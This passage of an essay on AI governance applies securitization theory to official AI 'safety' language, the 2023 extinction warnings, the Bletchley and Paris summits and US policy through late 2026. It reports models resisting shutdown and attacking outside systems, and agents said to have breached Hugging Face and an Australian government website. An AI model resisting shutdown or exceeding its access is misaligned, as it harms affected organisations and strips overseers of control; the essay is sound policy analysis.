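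Zeng's account fits the way Chinese officials pair development and security well, but it is less clear that the securitization succeeded by the Copenhagen School's standard. Local governments in China compete to support almost any industry that Beijing favors, so their spending on AI doesn't prove that they accepted the claim of a threat to survival, and subsidies are hardly extraordinary measures there.

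### A count of neighboring words

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, a January preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure what the word means to different governments. They collected official texts on AI from China, the European Union and the United States, published between 2023 and 2025, and used a program to record which words appeared together in every run of 15 consecutive words.

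The study used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) to find the closest neighbors of "safety" and *anquan*. NPMI compares how often two words appear in the same window of text with how often they would by chance. A score of 1 means the words only appear together, and 0 means they appear together as often as expected by chance.

| | Strongest neighbor | NPMI | Second neighbor | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
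| China | stability | 0.242 | evaluation | 0.226 |
| European Union | health | 0.517 | security | 0.319 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | reliability | 0.342 |

From these and related measures, Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments govern different things under the same name. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product that must pass inspection, the United States as an engineering system that should work reliably, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this *structural incommensurability*, meaning that the institutions have no shared object to compare. As a result, they argue, even officials who sincerely want to coordinate can't do so through technical adjustments alone. They don't claim that officials misunderstand each other's documents.

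The European result is well supported. "Health" appears 83 times, often near "safety" because European product law has long protected the two together.

The whole American result could have come from one sentence that mentioned both "robustness" and "reliability" near "safety". As the program moves through a text, a word that occurs once falls inside 15 successive windows. Guo and Zhang's tables show each of the two words in 15 windows, so each seems to occur only once in all their American texts.

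The Chinese result rests on about nine uses of "stability". The closest-scoring term about people, "rights and interests", scores 0.225 and occurs about five times, always near *anquan*, so a few more sentences could have put it first. The scores also can't be compared across countries. "Stability" appears near *anquan* 95% of the time, while "health" appears near "safety" only 73% of the time, yet the Chinese score is less than half the European one. This is because *anquan* is so common in the Chinese texts that almost any word will often appear near it by chance.

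"Stability" is also ambiguous. Guo and Zhang take it to mean social order, as it often does in Chinese politics. But engineers also use the word, *wending*, to describe a system that keeps running. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to provide a safe, stable and continuous service, and in the 2026 framework TC260 warns that cyberattacks could harm the stability and *anquan* of computer networks. If several of the nine uses are like these, the Chinese and American results concern much the same thing.

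The windows may also span more text than their stated size suggests. Working backward from Guo and Zhang's formula gives only about 2,000 windows for the American calculation, which means about 2,000 words. The 49 terms in their appendix account for more than 1,900 of those words, so they must have removed most other words before counting. Two terms in one window could therefore have been several sentences apart in the original.

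A larger problem is the choice of texts. Guo and Zhang name only one American document, President Biden's 2023 executive order. The most frequent term in their American texts is "automated system", with 209 uses, and "privacy" and "discrimination" are also common. "Security" appears only 25 times, and none of the terms they list is specific to national security. The American texts therefore seem to deal mostly with consumers and civil rights. If Guo and Zhang had included Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, the American vocabulary would probably have reflected more concern about rival states.

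The study also compares *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", with the English word "safety" alone. A fairer test would combine the neighbors of "safety" and "security" in the English texts. As it stands, this comparison would make China look unusual for mixing the two even if all three governments worried about the same dangers.

Chinese regulators make companies register their services and label AI-generated content, while European law relies on product assessments, so one procedure can't simply replace the other. Officials could still agree on some things, just as aviation authorities with different laws can investigate the same crash. Regulators in Beijing and Brussels could both check whether a model breaks out of a test environment, even if one of them also checks whether it repeats forbidden political opinions.

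### Agreement on words

The ambiguity of *anquan* could still mislead people. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns of an "imagined convergence" between China and the West. Its main example is a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and released in Chinese and English. The companies promised, among other things, a system for testing models. An English reader is likely to think of tests for dangerous capabilities, but a company could also keep the promise by checking that its chatbot says nothing the Communist Party forbids, since that too is a matter of *anquan*.

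Others find the vagueness of *anquan* helpful. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to include international concerns, especially existential risk, under the loosely defined heading of AI *anquan*. Officials worried about loss of control can then raise it as part of a subject that every Chinese agency already has to take seriously, without first persuading others to adopt a new priority. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further and writes that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

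Clark's claim is too broad, since few people at Anthropic would count export controls or ideological security as safety risks. But the skeptics' warning applies best to general promises about "AI safety", and Chinese officials no longer speak only in general terms. They use a separate word for loss of control, *shikong*, which is clearly distinct from censorship or a chip shortage. TC260's description of models that resist shutdown and attack outside systems is as specific as most Western ones.

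The wording of an agreement therefore matters. If Chinese and American negotiators promise to protect "AI safety", China can later say that an American chip ban breaks the promise, and the Americans can reply that they never agreed to that. The negotiators could avoid the word *anquan* by promising instead to tell each other when an AI system escapes its operators' control. Even then, Wang Lihong's agency might read an American report of an escape as a warning about AI in general, while Chen Yixin's ministry might read it as evidence that American AI threatens China.

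## Did the warnings of 2023 win over governments?

At the start of 2023, hardly any head of government talked in public about AI causing human extinction. That November, at a summit in Britain, the United States and China both signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm from AI. In between, scientists, company heads and politicians made a series of securitizing moves on humanity's behalf. These warnings clearly reached presidents and prime ministers, but it is harder to say what those leaders accepted.

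### Eight months of warnings

The first of the year's main warnings came in March, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Its signatories warned of "loss of control of our civilization" and called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not affect AI research in general or systems already on the market. It was still the most drastic demand in any of the year's main warnings. The letter collected more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading lab paused and no government forced one to.

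On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the gravest risks seriously, so that others would find it easier to say so. It was also addressing the wider public, which "deserves to know what the stakes are", as its director, Dan Hendrycks, said in Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the sentence, supporters hoped to bring the subject into the Overton window, the range of ideas considered respectable in politics. The signatories did not ask for any particular measure. Within days, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter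 very carefully.

Politicians then began to repeat the warning. In July, Britain used its turn as president of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on AI. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modeled on the one for climate change. The Parliament was already negotiating the AI Act, and the speech gave the Commission no new powers.

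Sunak did more than any other leader to promote the warnings. On October 26, at the Royal Society in London, he told an audience of scientists and journalists that humanity could, in the most extreme and unlikely cases, lose control of AI completely. He also said that people need not lose sleep over this yet and that Britain would not rush to regulate. A securitizing actor usually argues that a threat to survival requires immediate action, but Sunak gave his audience reason to wait.

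President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI four days later, and Sunak's summit opened at Bletchley Park on November 1.

### Why they listened to scientists and executives

Ministers and generals usually have the most authority to call something a threat, but in 2023 they mostly relied on the authority of AI developers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that AI's "creators themselves" had warned of existential risks, according to the verbatim record of the council's *9381st meeting* (2023). He also admitted to a "huge skills gap" in governments. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the same meeting that there were no agreed ways to test the most advanced systems, which left companies knowing far more about them than governments did. Ministers therefore had to ask the developers how dangerous these systems might become.

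The scientists had the better claim to be disinterested. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first among the signatories and mentioned their Turing Awards, the highest honor in computer science. Bareis and colleagues think that such names gave the warnings much of their legitimacy and press coverage. Hinton had left Google that same month to speak freely, and both men were casting doubt on the field that had made them famous. They gained public influence but little financial profit.

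Company heads had more to gain. A warning about extinction also advertises how powerful the product is, and it can give the person issuing it a role in writing the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The most telling evidence is that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the May statement, which required nothing of them, but none signed the March letter, which would have stopped their most valuable work.

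Like Kayser-Bril's evidence, this shows that they had interests to protect, but not that they were insincere. Meta's absence from the May statement counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory, because if talk of extinction were plainly good for AI companies, Meta should have signed too. Meta was releasing its models for anyone to download, so it had more to lose from strict controls than companies that kept theirs private.

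Clark's company was thought to benefit from alarm, but his speech to the Council was surprisingly restrained. He spoke of misuse and unpredictable behavior, asked for better testing, and said that governments could not leave AI to companies, including his own. The briefer who raised extinction was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also said that current AI was "not truly intelligent".

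### What the public believed

Polls suggest that many Americans found the threat believable. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, shortly before the extinction statement, 61% of respondents said AI could threaten civilization and 22% disagreed. In August, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 38% in December 2022.

These answers are weak evidence of people's priorities. Rethink Priorities, a research group, surveyed Americans in April and estimated that 51% would support a pause on some AI research, with 25% opposed. But when it asked them to choose the most likely of five causes of human extinction, only 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war. Someone can agree that AI might threaten civilization and tell a pollster that they support a pause without thinking about either afterwards.

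Pew's question is also a poor measure of fear for humanity, since people may be concerned about AI in daily life because of jobs or privacy. All three polls surveyed Americans. They support the claim that a large part of the American public accepted the description of the threat, at least when asked, but they don't show that it wanted the government to set aside ordinary rules.

### What governments did about it

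Britain responded mostly with money and expertise. In April 2023, Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which would test such models. The government passed no AI law, and companies gave the institute access voluntarily. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July.

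Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 because of how OpenAI handled personal data. This was the harshest step a Western regulator took against a leading chatbot that year, and it probably had nothing to do with human survival. The regulator used ordinary privacy law to do to one product roughly what the Future of Life Institute wanted for the next generation of models. The case supports Vuori's warning that harsh measures don't prove securitization.

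Biden's order is a better candidate for an extraordinary measure. He told the Commerce Department to make companies report when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the threshold that the European Union later adopted. The order's threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to say how they protected a model's weights and hand over the results of their safety tests.

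The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let presidents direct private industry for national defense. At the signing, Biden described it as a law for the most urgent moments, such as mobilizing for war or developing Covid vaccines. The part of the order about foreign customers who rent American computing power relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. In these respects, the order looks like a securitization, because a president named a danger to national security and used emergency legislation, without a vote in Congress, to demand information that companies had been free to keep secret.

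Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells look instead at what companies had to do, and place the reporting duty in normal politics, alongside similar duties in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Biden required less than drug regulators do. A drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine, whereas an AI developer only had to report its test results and could release the model regardless of them.

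The order's legal basis is also more ordinary than it sounds. The Commerce Department regularly uses the Defense Production Act to survey industries, and American presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in force at once, some for decades. The subject remained open to debate after the order. House Republicans held a hearing in March 2024 called "White House Overreach on AI", and officials had still not finished the permanent reporting rules when Donald Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

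The second reading is more convincing, because a duty to report suspends very little. But the appeal to security did have an effect, as the first reading holds, since it let Biden create the duty without asking Congress. In Vuori's terms, the government gained a new right, though a small one. The order mainly protected the United States. Its definition of the models it covers includes those that might evade human control through deception, but the order does not mention extinction.

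### What other states accepted

The Security Council can declare something a threat to international peace, as it did with the Ebola epidemic in 2014, and can impose duties on every state. It did neither when it met to discuss AI in July 2023. The meeting's record is the best evidence of how other governments received the warning, because they were answering it directly.

Brazil's ambassador used the theory's own term when he asked members "not to overly securitize the topic". He thought AI's main effects would come from peaceful uses, and he preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Russia's representative called the attempt to link AI in general to threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and opposed any supranational body to oversee it. The American representative talked about disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and military use. Albania's representative mentioned people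 who feared for civilization, but called them "more alarmist".

China's position was closer to that of the scientists. Its ambassador wanted humankind to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", which is a kind of emergency power, though he did not say who should press the button. He also accused some developed countries of obstructing other countries' technology in pursuit of hegemony, so he described both a shared danger and a rival.

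Mozambique's answer is the most useful for judging whether the securitizing move succeeded. Its deputy foreign minister said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states would have to negotiate a treaty to govern it. He withheld judgment on whether AI did pose such a risk. *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, omits the "if", so he seems to say that the evidence exists. A researcher who relied on the summary would wrongly count Mozambique as persuaded.

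The Bletchley summit produced more agreement. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, whether deliberate or not, and named problems of control as one possible source. Rivals such as the United States and China had not put this in a joint text before. But the declaration did not mention extinction, and it committed the signatories only to research, risk-based policies and further meetings.

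On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. This was closer to action but still voluntary, and the states willing to go further were mostly American allies. Kamala Harris, the American vice president, had asked in a London speech whether it is not existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She kept the word "existential" but changed the referent object from humanity to individual people, so the word could also cover the harms that critics of the extinction statement cared about.

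### Why the idea traveled further than the demands

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) offers a psychological explanation for why some AI is easier to securitize. People tend to think abstractly about distant things and concretely about familiar ones. Engineers and users have worked with commercial models and seen their mistakes, so they are harder to convince that these models threaten civilization. Hardly anyone has used a rival state's military AI, and governments keep it secret, so few people can contradict officials who call it a deadly threat. Max adds that states can create this distance by classifying research, and that rivalry makes audiences more receptive to such claims.

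The warnings of 2023 were mostly about future systems that nobody had used, and many people found them plausible. At the Security Council, by contrast, delegates judged AI partly by the chatbots they had tried. Brazil's ambassador opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT and remarked on its "conceptual imprecisions". Russia's representative had asked a chatbot whether AI threatened international peace, and used its answer to argue that the link was weak.

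But Max expects the people who work with these models every day to be the hardest to alarm, and in 2023 some of the world's most experienced researchers led the alarm. Pew's results also fit his theory poorly. Among Americans who had heard a lot about AI, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in December 2022 to 47% in August 2023. This doesn't refute him, because people can hear a lot about AI without using it. However, Max has not tested the theory, and it is hard to see what would count against it, because people can be familiar with GPT-4 as a product while the superintelligence it might lead to still seems remote.

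Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, put more weight on who benefits. They studied 31 texts by influential commentators on technology, including company heads and computer scientists, mostly written in the year after ChatGPT's release. Enthusiasts and people who feared catastrophe shared several assumptions, including that AI affects humanity as a whole and that a radically different future was coming fast. The researchers argue that such certainty and urgency leave little time for democratic debate and hand decisions to those who claim to understand the technology, often the companies themselves.

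This helps to explain the guest list at Bletchley, where executives sat with ministers and Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Elon Musk on stage. It is less persuasive about why governments acted. Officials at the Security Council mostly did not sound certain, though commentators may have. Guterres said that even AI's designers had "no idea" where it might lead, and Brazil's ambassador said that nobody fully knew what they did not know. The extinction statement gives no date or probability. Governments mainly responded by paying people to find out more, which makes sense if they were unsure. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also base part of their case on the weaknesses of models from GPT-4's generation, and that part is now less convincing.

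The difficulty of each measure seems to explain governments' choices better than either theory does. Governments adopted what was easy: the vocabulary, a research institute, and a reporting duty for models larger than any a company was then known to have trained. They declined the one difficult request, a pause, although more people supported than opposed it in polls. Leaders convinced that humanity's survival was at stake would presumably have done more. Sunak and Biden did about what one would expect of leaders who thought the scientists might be right and did not want to be blamed for ignoring them.

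In 2023, humanity securitization mostly got no further than a securitizing move. Much of the American public and many governments accepted that AI could be catastrophic, but no audience granted anyone exceptional powers to protect humanity. The United States came nearer to a partial national securitization, with a limited duty based on defense law. For most governments, the most advanced AI systems became a subject of normal politics, with budgets, officials and diplomatic meetings, whereas securitization theory describes issues leaving normal politics. The Bletchley signatories agreed to keep meeting, and France offered to host a later summit.

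## What changed at the Paris summit and after

France hosted an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, fifteen months after the Bletchley summit. Leaders who had discussed catastrophe in 2023 now announced investments. This looks like desecuritization, but an issue can leave the security agenda in several ways, some of which open it to debate while others end discussion of it.

### Four ways off the security agenda

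In *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, the political scientist Lene Hansen sorts the cases that scholars have called desecuritization into four forms.

In *change through stabilization*, the parties to a conflict stop describing it in security terms, although it continues in the background. Détente is the model. Neither side expected to resolve the Cold War soon, but each recognized the other as legitimate, so they could treat more of their dealings as economic or social matters. In *replacement*, one issue leaves the security agenda while another joins it. Hansen cites research on Turkey, where relations with Syria and Iran stopped being a security issue while Northern Iraq was becoming one.

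*Rearticulation* means offering a political solution to whatever made the issue threatening. Denmark and its German neighbors fought two wars over their border in the nineteenth century. A 1920 referendum and later policies toward the minorities on each side settled the matter so well that the border is now barely a political issue. *Silencing* removes an issue from security by excluding it, or the people it concerns, from politics altogether. After Sierra Leone's civil war, aid programs treated male fighters as a possible danger to the peace and paid for their return to civilian life. They classed female fighters as victims or camp followers, so the women missed out on that money.

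Hansen distinguishes the forms of desecuritization by what happens to the enemy and to public debate. Asking about the danger itself as well gives a workable test for telling them apart.

| Form | Has anyone resolved the original danger? | Does another threat take its place? | Can people still debate the issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilization | No, it stays in the background | No | Yes, more freely than before |
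| Replacement | Not necessarily | Yes | Sometimes, within limits set by the new threat |
| Rearticulation | Yes, or the parties believe so | No | Yes |
| Silencing | No | Not necessarily | No |

Real cases can combine these forms, and different governments can take different routes at the same time.

Any of them is also difficult to apply to AI because, strictly speaking, governments can only desecuritize what they have securitized. Hansen warns that the concept of desecuritization loses its value if it covers every issue that never became a matter of security. The warnings of 2023 had not led to exceptional powers to protect humanity, so there were none to take away in Paris. Governments could only take the warnings off diplomatic agendas and, in the United States, end the small reporting duty that Biden had based on defense law.

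### From Seoul to New Delhi

The first change was to drop "safety" from the summit's name. Britain had called its meeting at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next one in May 2024 as the AI Seoul Summit, and put innovation and inclusivity next to safety on the agenda. Yet companies made more specific safety promises in Seoul than anyone had made at Bletchley. Sixteen of them, one Chinese, promised to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

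France renamed the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit and changed its agenda to five themes, including jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. Catastrophic risk came under "trust in AI" rather than having its own theme. The first International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out twelve days before the summit, and safety researchers held much of their discussion at side events. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, who had repeated the extinction warning in 2023, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for Europe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

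In the best-known speech, JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. But he also described authoritarian governments as a threat. He said they had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance, that working with them meant accepting an "authoritarian master", and that the Trump administration would block their efforts.

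By the test above, this is replacement. Trump had already revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he made it American policy to sustain the country's "global AI dominance", partly for national security. Trump and Vance dropped the danger that AI itself might pose to everyone from the administration's agenda, leaving only the danger from foreign rivals. "Replacement" slightly overstates how new the focus on rivals was, because American officials had worried about Chinese AI since at least 2019 and Biden had restricted chip exports to China.

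Hansen suggests asking whether the new threat differs in kind from the old one. In Wæver's European example, a shared past replaced hostile neighbors as the threat. The United States moved in the opposite direction, from a danger with no enemy behind it to a rival state.

About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the summit's closing statement. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the prime minister's office denied. Whatever Britain's motive, its stated objection was not a move toward desecuritization, since it called for more attention to security.

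India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its themes were people, planet and progress, and safety was the subject of one of several working groups. Two Indian conglomerates each announced investments of $100 billion or more. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the delegates that the United States rejected global governance of AI. Yet the United States signed the closing declaration this time, and so did China. The declaration was probably easy to sign because it required so little. Of all the summits, this one comes closest to stabilization, because the two countries remained rivals but left the most serious dangers in the background and agreed on a text about other things.

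### Two renamed institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would have a new team on criminal misuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

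Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute doesn't fit any of Hansen's forms of desecuritization well, though people who regard Paris as the end of the safety agenda often count it as part of the retreat. The institute went on testing advanced models, and nobody claimed to have resolved the dangers it studied. In Wæver's account, calling something a security issue is also a stronger claim than calling it a safety issue, so if the new name moved AI anywhere on the Copenhagen School's scale, it moved it toward securitization.

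The referent object and the threat changed. In 2023, Sunak had spoken of humanity losing control of AI. Kyle spoke of protecting Britain's citizens from people who would use the technology against them. The securitization shifted from humanity to the nation, but both versions were rather mild, and neither gave the government new powers over companies.

Even this change affected the institute's work less than Kyle suggested in his speech. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, a subject that fit its old name at least as well as its new one. Bias is the only subject it clearly dropped. But hardly anyone had treated bias as a threat to survival, so dropping it was an ordinary political choice about what a public body should study.

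The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, a name that mentions neither safety nor security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In the same announcement, however, he assigned the center to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to look for hidden flaws in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. That September, the center published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The renaming therefore follows the pattern of Vance's speech, with desecuritization for American developers and continued suspicion of Chinese ones.

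### The subject that never left the United Nations

While the summits turned to investment, diplomats kept discussing AI at the Security Council. The United States convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. On April 4, 2025, less than two months after the Paris summit, Greece, South Korea and France organized an informal meeting. In September, South Korea's president chaired an open debate at which Yoshua Bengio spoke, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

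France's part in this shows how limited its own desecuritization was. France had sidelined catastrophic risk at a summit meant to attract investors, but it still treated AI as a possible threat to peace. It also had not silenced anyone, since the scientists could still publish their report and take it to other governments.

### The warnings of September 2026

By September 2026, people warning about loss of control could point to victims, which they could not do in 2023. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On September 23, while the Security Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and opened non-public files (The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). No hostile state was behind either breach. An American company's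 software had entered the systems of another company and of an American ally, so the breaches are hard to describe as part of a contest with China.

A week earlier, Secretary-General Guterres had named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, as Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reported. He may have meant "existential" loosely, since few people expect inequality to end humanity. When he opened the General Assembly's debate on September 22, he said that the danger was not technology but "technology without accountability". Although he had used the language of securitization to describe the threat, his requests came from risk management. According to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, he asked for responsible pacing of AI development,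 cooperation on testing, and a risk management framework with independent oversight.

France held the Council's presidency that month and called the meeting of September 23. Amodei told the members that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Bengio told them that they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone. His speech was a securitizing move on humanity's behalf. But according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), he asked for the most advanced AI to be licensed, as medicines already are in many countries. Amodei's requests included a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common testing standards and a way to report serious incidents across borders.

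Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." By his account, the attacker was American, and his company used a Chinese model for its defense because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The restrictions that developers add to make models safe had, in this account, hindered the defense.

The replies differed more sharply than in 2023. Before the General Assembly met, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China joined them (The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers*). At the Council, the British and French foreign ministers argued for common rules, and China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily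 News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Kratsios refused on behalf of the United States, telling the members, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." In 2023, Guterres had cited governments' ignorance of AI as a reason to build international expertise. Kratsios cited it as a reason against international control, and wanted each country to develop its own expertise.

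At Bletchley, 28 countries had agreed on a weak text. In 2026 a smaller group wanted a much stronger one, but the two countries that build most of the advanced systems did not join. The securitizing move had gained evidence and supporters but had not persuaded the most important part of its audience. The United States could also have vetoed any binding resolution.

France's change of course had lasted nineteen months, but its motives had changed less than its position. In the same week, Macron asked other countries to pool money for an open-source model so that none of them would become "the vassal of one of the great powers". France had played down the dangers of AI in 2025 partly to escape American dominance, and it still sought that independence in 2026 while warning about those dangers.

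### "Super intelligence" as a speech act

Trump had dismissed the warnings before the Council met. In mid-September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", as Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported. At the General Assembly on September 22 he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and compared the people warning about it to climate activists. He also announced a new name for AI, "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" made it sound fake.

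This announcement resembles Austin's example of naming a ship, because the success of each depends on the speaker's authority. Trump can tell federal agencies what to call things, but not newspapers or other countries, and he seemed aware of this. "Let's see if I have any power. Maybe I do, and maybe I don't," he told the Assembly, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tells U.N. He’s Renaming AI Based on a Social Media Poll*. The day before, he had asked his followers online to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence".

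Trump made the name official a week later with an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites and reports, and must not acknowledge the old terms where the order applies. The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in existing law. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition for Congress.

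The speech act worked within narrow limits but had very little effect. In Searle's formula, a chatbot now counts as super intelligence in executive branch documents. This requires civil servants to use a different word but changes nothing for developers.

The purpose of renaming AI "Super Intelligence" was perlocutionary, to change how people feel about the technology. The White House justified the change in a fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, by saying that the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of current systems. Hindustan Times instead links the change to AI's growing unpopularity, citing a Quinnipiac poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a data center in their community.

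Hansen points out that nobody can desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps everyone talking about threats. Trump's "hoax" remark has this weakness. His order avoids it by praising the technology without mentioning the danger.

But people warning about AI already used "superintelligence" for the kind of AI that many of them consider the most dangerous. If every chatbot is called "superintelligence", it becomes harder to discuss banning systems that don't exist yet. The name could also backfire by making ordinary products sound more powerful and alarming than they are.

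*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a late November article from the US government-funded broadcaster VOA, suggests that the name has not calmed fears about the technology. The article uses "SI" but explains that most people call it AI. It also reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had published an essay warning that humanity might not keep control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause and a ban on "artificial superintelligence". As the government uses the term, that ban would cover the software behind America.gov, a website that answers questions about federal services.

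### The White House accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do during training and use, and to make sure the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team and then an outside auditor would check these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would receive the results.

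Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories did not set up a common auditor or choose a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

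The accord is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim of a hoax. Two weeks after making that claim, he signed a promise that closely matches what had gone wrong at Hugging Face. He and the companies offered an answer to the danger, which points toward rearticulation. Hansen warns, though, that a settlement that leaves the original grievances unaddressed may be a silencing. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, and each of the six can choose its own auditor. The accord is better described as riskification that the government has left to the companies. The signatories concede that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later, so they have not closed the debate.

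The accord also left the competition with China untouched. Trump had told the General Assembly, "We're leading now over China by a lot," and said he would keep it that way (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American primacy as a matter of national security, it can describe slowing down as the real danger. This is commentary by an opponent of Trump, but it explains how the same officials can play down one threat from AI and insist on another. The argument also fits Trump's decision on October 4 to have Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

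### Who desecuritized what

By November, Trump had softened his language from "hoax" to risk. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported that at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he still opposed "globalist regulation" in any form, but called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. VOA adds that he and Xi Jinping agreed in China that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, although this is based on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account and appears in no written statement.

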